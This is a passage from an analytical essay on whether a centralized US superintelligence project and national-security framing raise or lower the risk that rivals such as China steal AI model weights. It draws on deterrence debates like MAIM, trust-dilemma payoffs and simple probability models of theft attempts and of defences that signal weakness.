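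The critic also suggested that China would react less to a project meant to make AI safe than to one meant to beat China. Hadshar agreed, but thought a project meant to beat China was much more likely, given how much Americans already talked about doing so. The commission's proposal uses the language of racing, which supports her view.

### Why one project might stop weaker thieves but not China

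Forethought argues that centralizing could have opposite effects on different thieves. Better security reduces the number of groups that can steal model weights. A criminal gang that could have robbed a private company might be unable to rob a guarded national facility, however much it wanted the weights. China has the skill and money to keep trying, and the AI race would give it a stronger motive than anyone else. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think a single project is more likely to slow the spread of dangerous AI to weaker actors than to reduce the chance that China steals the weights.

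This should encourage people who mainly fear that terrorists will use a stolen model to make a biological weapon more than people who want to preserve the American lead over China. Being a year ahead gives little advantage if a rival can copy the latest model. A country with a secure lead could also slow down and spend more time on safety.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralizing AI development would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain they are. Some of the remedies they consider could create new security problems. For example, a central project might do only the initial training and safety testing, and give several companies access to slightly less advanced models to adapt and sell. If the project handed over the weights, each company would have a copy worth stealing. The companies could instead adapt models that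 stayed on the project's own computers, but attackers could try to exploit every outside connection.

### What a rival might do if it couldn't steal

The argument so far has assumed that less theft is better. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give a reason to doubt this in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing to superintelligence depends on two premises: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival that accepted both premises would have to see an American project as a threat to its survival. It could try to keep up by stealing the research or try to stop the project by force.

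If spying works, a rival keeps pace and the United States gains little from racing, but if security stops the spying, the rival has more reason to attack. Extreme security could also put off talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman consider three possible exceptions and reject them all. The rival might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but data centres, power consumption and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

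The first way out is less hopeless than they suggest. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China was not yet convinced about AGI but would be later, and a government may want a head start over a competitor that has not begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from similar evidence, arguing that because China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, the United States should avoid provoking it. The two sides disagree about whether China will start racing whatever Americans do, and the public evidence does not settle that.

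Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's table appears to print the last two payoffs the wrong way round, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other state did.) If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

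$$10r > 2r + (1-r), \quad\text{so}\quad r > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that its rival will do the same. The payoffs are invented, and they would not fit a government that feared losing a trade war more than it feared a rival's superintelligence. But a state still needs some confidence that its rival will hold back, and governments get part of that confidence from inspection or spying.

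Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they endanger its security. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who checks that a lab isn't training a forbidden model might learn how it trains the permitted ones. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable for superintelligence, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe from outside. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, though they concede that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would make it harder.

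A rival would probably struggle to distinguish a national superintelligence project from civilian AI. Companies sell the same line of models that they hope will lead to superintelligence, and satellite photographs can't show what a data centre is training. A frightened rival would therefore want to see inside the project. Sealed buildings and vetted staff would keep the rival from taking the model weights, but they might also keep it from learning that the project was years from success.

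### Should labs remain vulnerable?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, also opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It argues that rivals would act against a state that made a bid for dominance. Each could sabotage the other's project, and fear of this would deter both from making the attempt. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The possible responses range from espionage, among the mildest, through covert sabotage to open attack.

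They think it implausible that a lab could make itself secure against a superpower. They also warn that hardening a project could push a rival to escalate, because a state that can't interfere quietly may do so violently. Spying is useful in this scheme, since a government with good information about a rival's project has less reason to panic.

A defender of the paper went further in a reply to critics, saying that stealing weights is arguably a way of carrying out MAIM because it narrows the gap between the two states. If so, a lab's failure to keep its weights from China could make war less likely. That benefit would come at most from theft by a state that might otherwise attack, not from a copy that reached a terrorist group.

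Critics doubt that MAIM would keep the peace. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare it with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is a clear event, and the victim usually knows who is responsible. AI, by contrast, improves in small steps, none of which obviously calls for an attack, and a country might conceal some of them. Sabotage might also fail, since the victim could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. A defender of MAIM replies that states can agree on red lines, such as putting thousands of AI systems to work on fully automated AI research. He thinks this would take months and that rivals would notice.

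Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate, partly because they think China could very likely steal a model now if it wanted to. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. If so, weights stolen just before automated research began could be worth far more than weights stolen a year earlier, and defences that arrived just after it began would come too late for the most important period.

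Wildeford and Delaney suggest that, instead of accepting MAIM, the United States could harden its projects, threaten massive retaliation and make it difficult for a rival to judge its progress. They acknowledge that this is risky. It would also give the rival's intelligence service a strong reason to step up its spying.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr makes a more practical objection to MAIM. He and two colleagues at RAND had argued that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so isn't credible. They wrote that under MAIM, each side would watch the other's AI development with "an intensity verging on paranoia". That would mean more spying on labs, and the spies would be more likely to misinterpret what they found.

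Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with some abilities arriving long before others, so he sees less reason for panic. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI industry. He also wants the United States to learn as much as it can about Chinese progress while hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of its own industry. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours making the AI industry more resilient over an all-out race.

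These proposals have conflicting effects on spying. Ten data centres are harder to bomb than one, but if each holds a copy of the weights, each needs guards and trustworthy staff. And if both countries hid more of their own work while trying to learn more about the other's, both would need more spies.

### Putting numbers on the balance

None of these authors estimates how many attacks a single project would provoke or prevent. A simple formula at least shows what the answer depends on. If a lab faces *n* independent attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one theft that year is

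$$1-(1-s)^n$$

Suppose that hawkish framing, which could be a speech or an entire national project, multiplies the number of attempts by *k*. The defences it prompts multiply each attempt's chance of success by *d*. The yearly risk becomes

$$1-(1-ds)^{kn}$$

Suppose a lab faces *n* theft attempts, each with probability *s* of succeeding, and that framing AI as a national security matter multiplies the number of attempts by *k* and each attempt's chance of success by *d*. When *s* is small, the original risk of theft is roughly *ns* and the new risk is roughly *kd* times as large, so the framing helps if *kd* is below 1. When *s* is larger, the framing can help even if *kd* is slightly above 1, because extra attempts add less risk when a lab is already easy to steal from.

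A hypothetical lab faces four spying attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, so its yearly risk of at least one successful attempt is 34%. Treating AI as a national security matter raises the number of attempts to six, but it also leads to defences that cut each attempt's chance of success to 5%. The lab is better off, because its yearly risk falls to 26%.

That calculation assumes the defences arrive at once. If they arrive a year late, the lab faces six attempts in the first year with its old defences, and its risk that year is 47%. Over two years the risk is 61%, compared with 57% without the national security framing. The two policies break even only in the third year, when the cumulative risk is about 71% with the framing and 72% without it.

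There is a rough general rule for the effect of the defence lag. While the lab waits, framing adds *k* − 1 times its normal yearly risk. Once the defences work, framing saves 1 − *kd* times the normal risk each year. If the lag is *L* years, the savings catch up after a total of about

$$T \approx L\,\frac{k(1-d)}{1-kd}$$

In the example, *T* is about three times *L*, so a two-year lag would delay the break-even point until nearly the sixth year. Aschenbrenner expected AGI within three or four years of his warning. With these invented numbers, a warning like his would have done more good than harm by then only if it led to working defences within about 12 to 16 months. The labs did improve some controls in that period, but nobody outside them knows how much this reduced *s*.

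The result changes a good deal under other assumptions, even with the same starting point of four attempts at 10%:

| Assumption | One year, no framing | One year, with framing and working defences | Two years, no framing | Two years, with framing and defences a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 34% | 26% | 57% | 61% |
| Rival already at full effort (*k* = 1) | 34% | 19% | 57% | 47% |
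| Better attackers (*s* doubles before defences halve it) | 34% | 47% | 57% | 86% |
| Defences useless (*d* = 1) | 34% | 47% | 57% | 72% |

A rival that is already doing all it can cannot try harder, so even late defences add protection without prompting more attacks. Harris and Harris come close to this position when they say that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. But an intelligence service can have an informant in a lab without making that lab its top priority, so it may still be able to try harder. If spies are already inside, measures to keep others out won't reduce *s* much, and the lab has to find the spies.

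The most worrying assumption is that the attackers get better. A state that moves a lab up its target list may assign its best hacking team instead of an ordinary one, as well as making more attempts. In the table, the better team doubles each attempt's chance of success to 20%, and the new defences bring it back to 10%. The lab has then spent a lot of money to face the same odds per attempt as before, with six attempts instead of four. RAND's distinction between SL4 and SL5 is relevant because defences that stop a leading service's routine operations (SL4) may fail against its top-priority ones (SL5).

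Defences would probably work against some attackers. Suppose that China makes one of the four yearly attempts, with a 25% chance of success, and weaker groups make the other three, with a 5% chance each. A national project leads China to try twice and cuts the weaker groups' chance to 0.5% per attempt, but leaves China's at 25%. The yearly risk of theft by a weaker group falls from 14% to 1.5%, but the risk from China rises from 25% to 44%, and the overall risk rises from 36% to 45%. This example illustrates Forethought's argument. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse it would be for a weaker group to have the weights than for China to have them.

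The formula probably exaggerates the harm from extra attempts, because real attempts are not independent. If a lab has one serious gap that every competent attacker would find, the first attempt succeeds and later ones add little, while without such a gap every attempt may fail. Extra attempts are most dangerous when they use a new method, for example when an intelligence service that had only sent phishing emails starts recruiting employees.

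### How defences can inform an attacker

Defences can also affect the number of attempted attacks because attackers can see some of the defences. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analysed this problem for sites that terrorists might attack. As Hausken summarizes the set-up in *Choosing what to protect*, a defender divides resources between two sites and knows how vulnerable one of them is, but the attacker doesn't. The defender has to spend first. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack, but it may also reveal that the site is weak.

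A simplified version for AI labs, again with invented numbers, shows how this can go wrong. A spy thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is weak. He would succeed 60% of the time against a weak lab and 20% against a strong one. The weights are worth 100 to him and an attempt costs 35. If weak and strong labs look the same, his chance of success is

$$0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.2=0.32$$

An attempt is worth 32 − 35 = −3 to the attacker, so he stays away. Now suppose that only the weak labs begin conspicuous security programmes, which reduce his chance of success against them to 40%. He can now tell which labs are weak, and an attempt on one is worth 40 − 35 = 5, so he attacks. A weak lab's risk of theft has risen from zero to 40% even though its security has improved.

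If the programme had reduced his chance of success to 30%, the attempt would have been worth −5 and the lab could have safely let him watch. Powell's general result is similar. When the more vulnerable sites are at least as hard to improve as the others, secrecy generally matters more than extra protection, and the defender does best by allocating resources the same way however weak the site is. When vulnerable sites are easier to improve, protecting them may be worth revealing the weakness.

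AI labs probably face both situations. If Coxon was right that OpenAI and Anthropic did no background checks, they could improve security substantially and cheaply by starting them, and should probably do so even if a foreign service noticed. Protecting weights from the best state hackers may require new hardware and redesigned buildings. A lab that publicly began that work to fix a serious weakness could alert foreign spies to it years before the fix was finished.

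A compulsory standard for all leading labs would avoid part of this problem, because a spy who sees every lab begin the same programme learns nothing about any particular one. In the example, his chance against a weak lab falls to 40%, but he can't tell which labs are weak, so his overall chance is 26% and an attempt is worth −9. A voluntary programme, such as the one Trump's June 2026 memorandum set up, could reveal more if participants' names leaked, since the labs that ask for help may be the ones that need it most. But they may instead be the ones that take security seriously, which would make the list less useful to a spy.

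Protecting one lab can also send attackers to another, as in the earlier example of the weapons laboratory and the university. A 2005 draft of *Choosing What to Protect* treats this as a side effect that a clever defender can exploit. The published version (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) found that a defender sometimes does best to leave a site undefended, and sometimes prefers a particular site to be more vulnerable even if reducing the risk there would cost nothing. An undefended site can draw an attacker away from something more valuable. A lab might apply this by leaving an unimportant system relatively exposed while it guards its weights, though it would need to be sure the system was unimportant.

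This result depends on the assumptions. Hausken describes a later model by Nikoofal and Zhuang in which the defender knows only the range of values the attacker might place on each target, and defends every target.

Bier and her co-authors also found that a defender prefers to allocate resources centrally. This supports giving one body responsibility for security across all the labs, since a lab that protects only itself has little reason to care where the thieves go next. It doesn't support merging the labs, however, because a national security office for AI could decide which data centre most needed guards while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to compete.

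### Improving security quietly

Labs and governments could also improve security without a public campaign, as Szilard tried to do when he appealed privately to Fermi. Today they could use confidential briefings for lab executives, security conditions in government contracts, and unannounced tests by friendly hackers. These measures lower the chance of a successful theft without signalling to a rival that the target has become more valuable.

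In the original example, suppose a public campaign brings six attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, for a yearly risk of 26%. A quiet effort that left the number of attempts at four would match that risk by cutting each attempt's chance of success from 10% to about 7.4%, roughly half the reduction the public campaign achieves. If the defences were late, the quiet effort would also avoid exposing the lab to extra attempts while it waited.

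But quiet defence may not be even half as effective. Congress is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a problem that nobody will describe to it. Private advice may be too weak to overcome the competitive pressure that Aschenbrenner described. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a silent lab was working on its defences or neglecting them.

Secrecy has its own risks, as Flyorov showed when he noticed the missing physics papers. Hidden defences can also stop an intruder but can't deter one. A spy who knew that a lab was very hard to enter might not try, so a lab with good security sometimes gains by showing it.

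A legislator can publicly argue for background checks and tighter control of model weights as protection against criminals, disloyal employees and misuse of stolen models, without hawkish talk of a race that America must win. Anthropic justified its 2025 controls largely by the danger that someone might use its model to help make biological weapons. Foreign audiences would still learn from such arguments that the model is powerful, but they would have less reason to think that the United States plans to dominate their countries. These arguments may also persuade fewer members of Congress, many of whom care more about China than about disloyal employees.

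Quiet defence would not reassure a rival that was already afraid, and the added secrecy could make that fear worse. The United States could partly avoid this by, for example, letting China verify the number and location of its largest data centres while keeping secret how the labs store their weights and which lab has the worst security. China would learn something about how fast American AI could advance, but very little that would help it break into the labs.
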